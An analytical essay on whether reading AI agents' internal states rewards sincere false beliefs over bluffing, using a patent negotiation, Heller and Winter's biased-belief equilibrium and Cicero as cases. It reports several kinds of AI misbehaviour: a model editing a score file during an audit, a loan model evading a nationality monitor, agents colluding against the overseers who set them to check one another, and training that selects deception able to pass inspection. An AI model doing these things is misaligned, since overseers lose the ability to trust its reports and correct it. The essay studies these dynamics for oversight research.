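# Whether reading an AI's internals rewards sincere false beliefs over bluffing

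## What it means to read an AI's beliefs, and to bluff or err under inspection

Inspecting an AI system means reading its internal states, as well as its words and actions, to learn what it believes or intends. A developer might do this to check that a model is honest, and a competitor might do it to gain an edge in a negotiation. Either could expose a bluff by seeing that what the system represents internally differs from what it displays. A false belief that the system really holds creates no such mismatch. So it seems possible that inspection, applied to enough systems for long enough, would favour AI agents that are sincerely wrong wherever being wrong is advantageous. This is a hypothesis about incentives, and no trained system is known to have ended up deceiving itself in this way.

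Suppose two AI agents negotiate over a disputed patent, each for a different company. If they don't settle, a court will decide who gets royalties worth 100, and each side will spend 15 on lawyers. The claimant's agent says it has a 60% chance of winning. The evidence supports only 40%, and the defendant's agent, which knows this, can also read the claimant's agent's internals. The claimant's agent's estimate of its chances determines the lowest offer it should accept. If it really believes 60%, it should refuse anything below 45 (60 minus 15 for lawyers), but if it believes 40%, it should accept 25. The defendant expects to lose 55 by going to court, so it would pay 45 if it had to.

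The claimant's agent may be lying, which makes its stated belief a feigned one, or bluff. It internally represents 40%, would settle for 25 if pressed, and says 60% because it expects this to influence the defendant. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a poker player who bluffs because of a belief about how the opponent will react, and who would play differently if that belief changed. A defendant that reads the 40% can offer 26 and wait for the agent to accept.

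The agent may instead hold a sincere false belief. It represents its chance of winning as 60%, and it would turn down an offer of 40 and go to court. Inspection confirms that the claimant believes its claim. Knowing that the belief is mistaken does little to help the defendant, because the claimant will still refuse 40. If the error persists because opponents keep paying, and not because of any evidence, it is a distorted belief. An agent that has misread the case law is making an ordinary mistake.

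The agent may also have no estimate behind its words. Training may have left it with a habit of announcing a 60% chance whenever anyone mentions a court. Smith and colleagues compare this kind of reflex to an opossum playing dead, and their machine example is a model that developers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Telling a reflex from a lie requires varying the circumstances. For a dog that whines at the door so it can play in the garden, their test is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, that suggests conditioning.

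Role-play is harder to classify. The company may have told its agent to act as a supremely confident litigator, and the agent may represent 60% only while it plays the part. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this, which they take as a sign that the instruction had changed its belief about its own identity. In the more theatrical scenarios in MASK, a benchmark of lying, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always returned it to its ordinary behavior. An instruction to adopt a persona can therefore change a model's beliefs or only its behavior, and the defendant would want to know which had happened.

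Finally, the claimant could get its 45 without any false belief. It represents 40%, says so, and carries a rule, which the defendant can verify, to reject any offer below 45. Game theorists study such readable commitments in games where the players are programs that read each other before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights and company bylaws as programs too. Its main case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of its own code, so two CliqueBots cooperate and neither gains by switching to another program. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is less strict. It searches for a proof, up to a set length,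 that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If the limit is long enough, two DupocBots cooperate. The reasoning concerns the opponent's behaviour rather than its syntax, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains for a similar program, FairBot.

However, a readable commitment is only as credible as its verification. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify submitted code, whereas neural weights are opaque. A rule that exists only in the weights might bind the claimant without convincing anyone else that it does.

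### What "belief" means for a network

All this assumes that a network can have beliefs in some useful sense. A workable definition of a belief is a representation that tracks truth, that the system uses in inference, and that guides its behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, develop this into four requirements, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on questions the model would be expected to get right. It should be coherent, so that strong belief in a sentence goes with disbelief in its negation and rewording the sentence doesn't change the belief. It should be uniform, working the same way for the locations of cities as for the sizes of numbers, and the model should actually use it.

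The accuracy requirement applies to the representation as a whole, so it leaves room for individual false beliefs. Researchers can use plain matters of fact to learn how a model internally marks sentences as true, then check which other sentences it marks the same way. A sincere false belief is a false sentence that the model marks as it marks true ones.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its answer. In the patent case, lowering the claimant's internal estimate from 60% to 40% should make it accept lower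 offers. If nothing changes, the estimate wasn't guiding its decisions about offers.

Researchers can also infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put sixteen questions to each model about a single unknown, such as whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they fitted one number, which they interpreted as the degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. It predicted these answers well for the most capable models. Weaker models gave less consistent answers, and their willingness to act changed when the same choice was presented as a bet. This is relevant to the negotiators, since the defendant cares about the 60% because it should predict a refusal.

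Philosophers dispute whether any of this amounts to belief, and Smolin and Wilder leave the question open. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but call the evidence inconclusive. They also worry that even if models do have degrees of confidence, the methods for measuring them may not be accurate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality, while *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing mental states to the models as long as we don't assume these states are equivalent to ours.

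Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) hold in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state is a belief because truth is its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, unlike a false imagining. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states are judged by their fit to the data, and that further training for truthfulness can make truth the standard. If training shaped a representation for its effect on rivals, it is doubtful on this account that the representation would be a belief, however firmly it governed the agent's conduct. Whether it counts as a belief makes no difference to predicting what the agent will do, so the functional definition seems the better one to work with.

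### How the reading is done

A network turns each piece of text into activations, which are long lists of numbers computed layer by layer. The most common way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier. Researchers run a model on many statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and train the probe to separate the two groups. The probe then scores new statements from their activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein liken this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. But a probe learns whatever separates the training examples, which could be "widely believed" or "easy to check online" instead of "true". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that some probes failed once the statements included negations.

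A second source is the reasoning text that many models write before answering, which can be read without special tools. Smith and colleagues think that current models can hardly carry out complicated deception without writing the plan down. But the text does not always accurately reflect the computation behind it, and a more capable model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. An inspector can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the model lied a moment ago. The term "lie detector" covers any of these methods when used to estimate whether a model asserts what it believes to be false, regardless of how well the method works.

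More recent work looks for concepts that a model could put into words but has not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an instrument called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the underlying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the construction. Take the activation *h* at some layer and nudge it slightly. The nudge carries through to the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word, both at that point in the text and at every later point. A matrix, the Jacobian, records this effect to a first approximation. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

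J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

They then multiply *h* by J and apply the model's own output step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The reading is the list of highest-scoring words. Because of the averaging, this list shows what the activation tends to make the model output, whether or not the model outputs it this time.

In at least some tests, the model used the concepts that these readings identified. When Anthropic gave its Claude model a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The method is also relevant to the problem of roles, since "fictional" tends to appear as Claude starts a turn as another character.

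As its makers acknowledge, the lens mainly covers concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of one), and it captures the underlying structure only approximately. It also produces a list of words rather than propositions. If the claimant's list contained "court", "lose" and "pretend", the defendant would learn a good deal, but not that the agent puts its chances at 40%.

All of these instruments depend on there being something in particular to read. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions this assumption with the example of a chess program that searches a tree of moves. The program can be said to know that one move is better than another, but that knowledge is spread over the whole search, and no single variable holds it. Some beliefs in a network may be like this, in which case a clean reading would show only that the inspector looked in the wrong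 place.

### Rivals and overseers

The defendant's agent is a rival trying to predict the other side's conduct, such as whether it will take 30. For this purpose, a sincere belief in 60% and a verified rule against accepting offers below 45 are nearly equivalent, and it hardly matters whether the belief is true.

An overseer, such as the developer of the claimant's agent or an outside auditor, wants to know whether the agent is honest and safe to leave running. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw the model edit a score file when its task was to improve the system being scored, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A sincere false belief would pass the honesty part of such a check but could still do harm, because the claimant's own company may rely on the forecast and go to court with poor odds of winning.

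Overseers also tend to see more than rivals do. A developer has the weights, and often the training data, earlier versions and logs, so it can attempt formation inspection, which shows how a belief came about. A rival is unlikely to get even present-state inspection, which shows only what the system represents now. Duclaux and colleagues model such partial access as a map from the opponent's actual program to a probability distribution over the programs it might be. Under full transparency, the distribution puts all its weight on the actual program, and under no transparency, it is the same for every opponent. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. They regard this as a warning, because the cooperation represents AI agents colluding against the people who set them to check one another. An overseer may therefore want to read the agents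 itself and stop them from reading each other. This restriction might not always hurt the agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which the ability to simulate another player helps when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

### How a distorted belief could spread

A developer could train the belief into the model. Smith and colleagues describe a technique in which developers generate documents about a fictional world where some claim is true, then fine-tune a model on them. This does not always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, but a company could try fine-tuning its negotiator on a few thousand invented reports of courtroom victories.

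Training could also reinforce the belief without anyone intending it. If a negotiator is rewarded for good settlements and a monitor penalises detectable bluffs, training will strengthen whatever gets past the monitor and still produces good settlements. Smith and colleagues' nearest example is a model for assessing loan applications. Its training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a reflex rather than a plan. Nothing suggests that the model came to believe anything false about the applicants, so the example shows only that pressure from a monitor can change a model's behaviour.

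Copying doesn't require any single agent to change. If companies keep the negotiators that do well and drop the rest, an overconfident one that wins good settlements will become more common, even if it became overconfident by accident. Duclaux and colleagues model this kind of process with replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average.

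Lastly, an agent could edit itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language-model agents play ten rounds in which each could read the opponent's previous program and the history of play before writing a new program. Those agents were rewriting strategies, but rewriting a belief is stranger. An agent that raised its own estimate from 40% to 60% would have to know, while doing so, that 40% was the better figure. It would then have to erase that knowledge too, or it would still be bluffing.

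## The case that inspection rewards sincere false belief

However a false belief gets into an agent, it will spread only if agents that hold it do better than agents that don't. The argument that inspection gives them this advantage runs as follows, with the patent dispute as the example:

1. A belief changes what an agent does. A claimant that believes 60% turns down any offer below 45.
2. Others who know about the belief adjust to the conduct it will cause. The defendant drops its plan to offer 26, because the claimant would refuse.
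3. The adjustment can favour the holder of the belief. The defendant pays 45, whereas an accurate claimant would have received 26.
4. A feigned belief loses this benefit once others can read it. The defendant reads the 40% and offers 26 after all.
5. A sincere false belief keeps the benefit, because reading it confirms that the claimant will refuse.

Without inspection, sincerity can be slightly worse than bluffing. Suppose the defendant assumes that every claim of 60% is a bluff and offers 26. A bluffer accepts, but a sincere believer goes to court, where it can expect only 25. The defendant loses far more, since it pays 55 on average instead of the 45 that would have settled the case, so it has its own reason to read the claimant's agent.

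The argument assumes that the belief governs the agent's conduct even when acting on it is against the agent's interests. If the claimant's agent would accept 40 as the trial approached, the defendant could ignore its belief that it had a 60% chance of winning. The argument also assumes that the opponent would rather give way than face the alternative, which limits how far the claimant can usefully overestimate its chances. A claimant that believed its chance was 69% could hold out for 54, and the defendant would still rather pay than go to court. A claimant that believed its chance was 75% would refuse anything below 60, so the case would go to court and the claimant would get its 25.

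The argument also assumes that whoever selects the agents rewards results rather than accuracy, and that an agent with the false belief loses no more elsewhere than it gains in the negotiation. The opponent must be able to read the agent's internals reliably enough to act on the reading, and the agent must have no easier way to make its refusal credible, such as a verifiable rule against accepting less than 45.

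### Biased-belief equilibrium

Economists have mostly blamed people's persistent mistakes about one another on cognitive limits. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, argue that a mistaken belief can also last because it changes how others behave in ways that benefit the person who holds it. Learning from experience can then reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it.

In their model, two players each choose a strategy, such as a price or an amount of effort. Player i chooses s_i, the opponent chooses s_j, and player i's actual payoff is π_i(s_i, s_j). Each player i also has a biased-belief function, ψ_i. When the opponent plays s_j, player i believes the opponent is playing ψ_i(s_j). An accurate player always perceives the opponent's real strategy. A player with a "blind" belief perceives the same strategy whatever the opponent does.

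These functions produce a biased game, in which each player tries to maximise its payoff against the strategy it perceives:

π_i(s_i, ψ_i(s_j))

In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what that player believes the other's strategy to be, and each player's belief function is a best reply to the other's. The belief functions are not in equilibrium if one player's actual payoff would rise after that player was given a different function and both players settled on new strategies. So players choose strategies based on their beliefs, but actual payoffs determine which beliefs can be part of an equilibrium.

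Sometimes the players could settle on more than one outcome after such a switch. The weak version of the equilibrium requires only that the switch leave the player no better off in at least one of these outcomes, while the strong version requires this in all of them. Heller and Winter's main version lies in between, and disregards outcomes in which the opponent reacts to a change it can't perceive. The main and strong versions also require beliefs to be monotone. If the opponent raises its price, for example, the player may misjudge the size of the increase but can't think that the price has fallen. Without these restrictions, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria in many games, so the theory predicts little.

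Heller and Winter say that biased beliefs can give their holders an advantage only if agents are committed to following those beliefs and respond optimally to the behaviour that their counterparts' biases induce. They suggest that people's commitment might come from reading partisan newspapers, following an ideology or having a narcissistic personality, all of which also give others some evidence of the bias. An AI agent's fixed weights might commit it to its biased beliefs, and inspection might give others evidence of the bias.

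The model's belief functions describe what a player thinks its opponent is doing, but the claimant's false belief is about a court. Applying the model to beliefs about facts is therefore an analogy. It seems a close one, because the claimant's belief matters to the defendant only through the conduct it causes.

### What a false belief earns in a simple market

One of Heller and Winter's examples makes the effect of inspection easy to calculate. Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to make. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing, so firm i earns:

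s_i(1 − s_i − s_j)

A firm that expects its rival to produce s_j maximizes its profit by producing (1 − s_j)/2. If both firms have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9 (about 0.111).

Suppose one firm is convinced that its rival makes nothing. It makes 1/2 and expects to earn 1/4. A rival that sees this belief does best by making 1/4. The price then falls to 1/4, and the deluded firm earns 1/8 (0.125), which is half of what it expected but more than it would earn if it knew the truth. The rival's earnings drop to 1/16.

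If the rival can't see the conviction, it keeps producing 1/3. The deluded firm still produces 1/2, so the price falls to 1/6 and the deluded firm earns 1/12 (about 0.083). The false belief therefore raises the firm's earnings only if the rival can read it, and otherwise lowers them.

Inspection has the opposite effect on a bluff. Suppose a firm pretends to believe that its rival makes nothing, and the rival falls for it and cuts its output to 1/4. The bluffer's best quantity is then 3/8 rather than 1/2, and it earns 9/64 (about 0.141), more than the sincere believer gets in either case. If the rival can read the bluffer, it sees that the bluffer won't make 1/2. Both firms go back to making 1/3, and the bluffer earns 1/9, the same as an honest firm.

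So a pair of accurate firms is unstable if each watches the other and responds to what it sees, since either would gain by becoming deluded. Heller and Winter describe a rigid belief that prevents this. If a firm expects its rival to produce 1/3 and ignores any sign to the contrary, it will keep producing 1/3 even against a deluded rival, which then earns only 1/12. The rigid firm earns 1/18 instead of the 1/16 it would earn by responding, but its rival no longer has an incentive to become deluded. A firm might therefore have reason to refuse to inspect its rivals, if it could make the refusal credible.

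The deluded firm is what Heller and Winter call a "strategically stubborn" player. They prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player holds a fixed belief regardless of what the opponent does, while the opponent has accurate beliefs and adapts. The stubborn player gets the payoff it could have got by committing to an action before the opponent responds, provided that action is a best reply to something the opponent might do. It can't do better by changing its beliefs, and the accurate player can't influence it.

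Only one of the two players in this equilibrium is deluded. If both firms were convinced that the other produced nothing, each would produce 1/2, the price would be zero, and neither would earn anything. Heller and Winter draw the two players from separate populations, so one side of a market could consist entirely of deluded agents. In a single population whose members meet at random, inspection in this game would sustain only a deluded minority. If that population contained only accurate firms and firms convinced that their rivals produce nothing, and all of them could read each other, replicator dynamics would take the deluded share to 2/11, or about 18%. Both types would then earn about 0.102 on average, less than the 0.111 they would all earn if everyone were accurate.

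### Wishful thinking and pessimism

Being convinced that a competitor makes nothing is wishful thinking, which Heller and Winter define as perceiving the opponent's strategy as better for oneself than it is. They show that biased-belief equilibria generally involve wishful thinking in two common kinds of game.

In games of strategic complements, when one player does more, the other wants to do more as well. One example is a joint project in which each partner's payoff is the product of both partners' efforts, minus the cost of its own:

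s_i s_j − s_i²/(2ρ)

A higher ρ means that a partner's effort reduces its own payoff by less. If ρ is 0.8, an accurate partner puts in 80% of the effort it expects from the other, so two accurate partners can only settle at zero effort. If each instead overestimates the other's effort by a quarter, up to the maximum effort of 1, both can settle at 0.8 and earn 0.24 each.

An accurate newcomer to a population of such optimists would do slightly better at first, putting in 0.64 against a partner's 0.8 and earning 0.256. But once its partners recognised it as different, they would match its lower effort. It would then cut its effort to 0.512, they would match that too, and eventually neither side would put in any effort. Heller and Winter use this example to show how selection could preserve a bias. Agents adapt fairly quickly to the opponents they meet, while new agents join more slowly and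 copy the beliefs of agents that have earned high payoffs. Hardly any of them copy the accurate newcomers, because those newcomers end up earning nothing.

In this story, the newcomer's partners only need to recognise that it belongs to a group that behaves differently, and to learn how that group behaves. They don't have to read its beliefs, so a track record could partly replace inspection. Inspection would add most when agents meet only once or have no history that others can check.

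In games of strategic substitutes, such as the quantity game, when one player does more, the other wants to do less. A firm that underestimates its rival's output makes more itself, and the rival cuts back, which benefits the optimistic firm.

Whether wishful thinking helps both players depends on the game. In Heller and Winter's example of price competition, which involves strategic complements, two accurate firms each charge 1 and earn 1/2. If each thinks the other charges 1 more than it really does, both charge 2 and earn 1, at their customers' expense. A firm that is more optimistic than its rival earns less than the rival. In the quantity game, the more optimistic firm earns more than its rival, but shared optimism hurts both. If each thinks the other makes 0.25 less than it really does, each makes 5/12 and earns about 0.069.

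Pessimism arises in less common games, where one player wants to do more when its opponent does more, but the opponent wants to do less when the first player does more. Heller and Winter's examples include a market where one firm sets its price and the other its quantity, and some contests between a favourite and an underdog. If the first player underestimates what the opponent is doing, it does less itself. The opponent then does more, which benefits the pessimist.

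In some games, biased beliefs of this kind bring no advantage. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, players in a biased-belief equilibrium earn what they would have earned with accurate beliefs, because anyone who earned less could recover the difference by switching to accurate beliefs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, readable commitments like CliqueBot's can produce cooperation, but false beliefs about the opponent can't, because defecting is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The case for sincere false belief applies mainly to negotiations, markets and joint projects, where players can gain from each other's restraint or effort and where beliefs affect what they do.

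### Choosing an agent's beliefs for it

Heller and Winter also interpret their model as one of delegation. Two unbiased principals, who care about the actual payoffs, each choose the bias of an agent to play for them. The agents then play, and each can observe the other's bias. Heller and Winter prove that the weak version of their equilibrium corresponds to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this two-stage game, meaning that neither principal would gain by choosing a different bias, given how the agents would then play. Their main version corresponds to a refinement of the two-stage game.

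This reading fits a developer deploying an AI agent quite well. A company can look for an optimistic lawyer, but it can't choose exactly what the lawyer will believe about the case. A developer can at least try to train a chosen belief into an AI model, and the weights stay the same during a negotiation unless the developer changes them. Inspection lets the other side observe the bias, as the theoretical model requires. Delegation also means that the company doesn't have to deceive itself and then forget that it did. It can know that its chance in court is 40% and deploy an agent that believes the chance is 60%.

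However, the company's knowledge may undermine the agent's commitment. If the company can overrule its agent, the defendant can ignore the agent's 60% estimate and wait for the company to accept 26. The belief binds the company only if the company has given up the power to settle and the defendant knows it has. The agent might also learn the truth during the negotiation. The defendant's agent could show it the relevant case law, which might lower its estimate to 40% without changing its weights. Heller and Winter assume that players' belief functions stay fixed during play, so their results don't cover an agent whose error an opponent can correct.

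A developer that can shape its agent this precisely might prefer to give it accurate beliefs and a rule to follow. In the quantity game, an agent that knows what its rival is doing but follows a verifiable rule to make 1/2 earns the same 1/8 as the deluded agent. The advantage comes from the commitment to make 1/2. A false belief would be a better way to create that commitment only if rivals could verify beliefs more easily than rules, or if the rule were harder to build.

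### Cicero

In an online discussion of interpretability, one participant argued that Cicero, an AI system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had already benefited from being sincerely wrong about what it would do later. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 online games with people, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%.

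According to this argument, Cicero never lied about its intentions, but it overestimated how cooperative it would be. It could sincerely promise not to attack an ally, then change its plans and attack. Anyone who read its internals at the time of the promise would have found no intention to break it. Its poor predictions supposedly persisted because they made its messages more convincing. The same participant suspected that training away the visible signs of deception could produce other systems like this.

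The paper gives some support to the idea that Cicero could be sincere and wrong. A planning module chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit a set of planned moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent. For the current turn, the intent included the move Cicero planned to make. But Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message and played its latest plan at the end of the turn, so a message could match the plan when it was sent but not when the players moved. For later turns, the intent came from a model that imitated human players. Cicero's messages about those turns in effect reported what a person might do in its position, which could easily differ from what its planner would later choose.

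But these predictions probably didn't guide Cicero's actions as beliefs would. They shaped its messages, but Bakhtin and colleagues say that it reasoned about dialogue purely in terms of the current turn's moves. Its planner seems to have chosen moves without relying on the language model's promises about later turns.

The paper also offers little support for the claim that Cicero's errors persisted because they persuaded people. The language model learned to imitate messages from human games, with no reward for winning. Reinforcement learning shaped the planner, but the researchers left conversations out of that training because simulating them would have taken too much computation. The closest thing to selection for persuasive messages was a filter that estimated how each candidate message would affect the value of Cicero's intended move and rejected messages that lowered it. The filter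 could favour some messages over others, but it didn't train Cicero to make worse predictions. Cicero's opponents also couldn't read its internals, so its success is not evidence of how sincere errors fare under inspection.

Critics have also disputed Cicero's sincerity. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, made a commitment that it allegedly never intended to keep. Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest", but acknowledge that its messages occasionally contradicted its plans. A broken promise is compatible with either account. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) proposes comparing the orders that players enter before talking to anyone, the intentions they express in their messages, and their final orders. This can identify broken commitments, but the paper acknowledges that it can't capture all deception, because deception depends on a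 player's internal state.

Cicero's intents are part of that internal state, so researchers with access to them could test the argument more directly. They could check whether Cicero's predictions about later turns were too cooperative more often than too hostile. They could then replace those predictions with forecasts from Cicero's own planner and have it play again. If it won just as often, the errors had probably not been helping it.

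## The case that inspection rewards accurate belief

In Heller and Winter's quantity game, a firm with accurate beliefs earns the same 1/8 as a deluded one if others can see that it is committed to producing 1/2. An agent with accurate beliefs can also do things a deluded agent can't, such as prove that its case is as strong as it claims. So inspection might reward accuracy instead, by giving others grounds to trust agents that know the truth.

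### Commitment without the error

Thomas Schelling argued as early as 1956 that an irreversible commitment to a strategy may serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. Unlike a deluded firm, a firm that commits itself in this way has no false belief to affect its other decisions.

A rule can also be more selective than a delusion. Under one such rule, a firm produces 1/4 if it can verify that its rival follows the same rule, and otherwise responds as an ordinary accurate firm would. Two firms with this rule split the monopoly output, and each earns 1/8 without holding any false beliefs. The deluded firm earns that much only at its rival's expense.

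The rule would also spread in the mixed population where about 18% of firms end up deluded. Firms with the rule earn as much as other accurate firms against everyone else and more against each other, so they gradually replace the other accurate firms. Deluded firms earn 1/8 from firms with the rule, which is no more than firms with the rule earn from each other, and nothing from other deluded firms, so their share falls towards zero. Customers lose because this is a cartel, and it works only if firms can verify each other's rules.

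An agent with accurate beliefs can see what it gives up by keeping a commitment, so it has a reason to break it. Once the rival has cut its output, the bound firm would earn more by making 3/8, as a successful bluffer does, than by keeping its commitment. The deluded firm sees no such gain, because it thinks 1/2 is already its best output. The temptation is larger in the patent case. A claimant that knows its chance is 40%, and has a rule against accepting less than 45, loses 15 if it turns down a final offer of 40 just before trial. A claimant that believes its chance is 60% thinks it is giving up 40 to get 45.

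This difference matters only if the agent or its owner can still change course, and can do so undetected. Duclaux and colleagues define the second condition precisely. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program it submits, it could substitute one that looks identical to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. They prove that if both players can do this, then, leaving aside strategies that randomise, the possible equilibrium outcomes with readable programs are the same as in the ordinary game. In one of their examples, a rival knows an agent only from its behaviour on a set of test inputs, so the agent could behave differently on every other input.

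The theorem is also a problem for false beliefs. The defendant learns nothing useful from a reading of 60% if the claimant's agent could give that reading and still accept 26. A false belief has the advantage over a rule in a fairly narrow set of cases, where a rival can read what an agent believes, can't check what the agent will do at the last moment, and can count on the agent to pursue its interests as it sees them.

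One solution is to put the commitment in a mechanism simpler than the agent's mind. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that a mechanism can be transparent if it is simple and separate from the agent's more sophisticated thinking. The claimant's company could run its agent behind a short program that discards any offer below 45. Or it could pay 20 into escrow and forfeit the money if it ever settles for less than 45. An offer of 40 would then be worth only 20, which is less than the 25 it expects from court, so even an agent that knows the truth would want to refuse. The escrow holder would have to be someone who wouldn't quietly return the money for a share of it. Leskelä warns that simple mechanisms like these are inflexible, and that a clever agent may still find a way to defect by arranging its surroundings.

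Leskelä also expects threats to be harder to commit to than cooperation, because a target has little reason to help verify a threat against itself. This is less of a problem for the claimant, because a defendant that mistakes a real refusal for a bluff also loses money, so it should want to check.

Checking may be difficult even when a rival wants to do it. Leskelä doubts that the ability to interpret an agent's decisions is enough to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if one side is much more capable than the other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored the code, and a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

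Language models have made this easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that agents built on them wrote programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, a language model interprets strategies written in plain prose. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such commitments face problems if others can't inspect the code fully or if its owner can change it after the inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical. Most of these problems also apply to beliefs, since a developer can retrain a model after a rival has read it.

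Englmaier (2011), in *Commitment in R&D tournaments via strategic delegation to overoptimistic managers*, models firms competing in research and finds that hiring an overoptimistic manager is a profitable way to commit to an investment strategy. The manager's optimism may serve in place of a contract, which suggests that a contract could work instead. AI developers have more ways to write a binding contract than an employer does, and a rule outside the model's weights is probably easier to build and verify than a false belief inside them. Where such rules are available, the argument that sincere false beliefs are useful for commitment is much weaker.

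### Proving a strong case

Until now, both sides in the patent dispute knew that the evidence supported 40%. Suppose instead that only the claimant knows whether its case is weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. The defendant can offer 45, which either kind of claimant would accept, or 25, which only a weak claimant would accept. If the low offer fails, the defendant expects to pay 75, including its legal fees. So it will make the low offer whenever it thinks the probability of a strong case is below 40%. A claimant with a strong case then goes to court, and the two sides waste 30 on lawyers because the claimant couldn't prove that its case was strong.

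DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study this kind of failure in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their example, which has the same structure, two countries are on the verge of war and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is.

Letting the other side look doesn't always solve the problem. A defendant that learns the chance is 60% can offer 45, which is what the claimant expected from court anyway. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this. A principal who learns an agent's private information sets terms that leave the agent no better off than if it had walked away, so the agent has no reason to prefer full disclosure. Looking may also reveal too much. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, inspectors who come to assess the army also discover a weak point that their own country could attack, so the strong country would rather fight than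 admit them. The claimant's files might likewise show that another of its patents is invalid.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting players make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, in effect a program that can respond to the other players' devices. The device determines what the player does and to whom it discloses its private information. The claimant's device might open the files if the defendant's device commits to paying 60 for a strong case and 40 for a weak one, and to leaving the other patent alone. Otherwise it would keep the files closed and go to court. If the defendant submits a matching device, they settle, and each side is 15 better off than at trial. A claimant with a weak case would like to pass for one with a strong case, but disclosure in this model is verifiable, so a player can only show its true type or show nothing.

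DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a result much more general than this example. Some set of devices makes an outcome an equilibrium if the players could bring it about together and it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and told it nothing. Players that submit the agreed devices disclose their private information to one another and carry out the plan. The others punish any player that submits a different device, and they don't disclose their information to it. Some outcomes that players can reach this way are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, given the facts. Earlier work by Forges had no verifiable disclosure, so it could support only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its type. That would rule out paying 60 for a strong case and 40 for a weak one, since every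 claimant would say its case was strong.

The theorem assumes that the devices control what players do, that disclosure is truthful, that players have the same prior probabilities, and that they can coordinate using a shared source of randomness. It shows that efficient outcomes are possible, but not that agents will settle on them, because many worse outcomes are also equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present AI system has the transparency and commitment ability that the theorem requires.

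They do give a program that would approximate it. It discloses and cooperates if it finds that the other programs do. With a small probability ε it does so regardless, which stops the programs from simulating each other forever. This leaves it slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, an opponent could gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by deviating. The program must also be unable to detect how deep in a simulation it is, or an opponent's program could cooperate whenever it was being simulated and defect in the actual game.

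More awkwardly, an agent that shares its code so that others can verify its commitments may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module, or having copies of the agents read each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if any copy tries to leak something. Either way, the agents need some control over what others can read. If the defendant can read everything, a claimant that knows its case is weak gets 26, as before.

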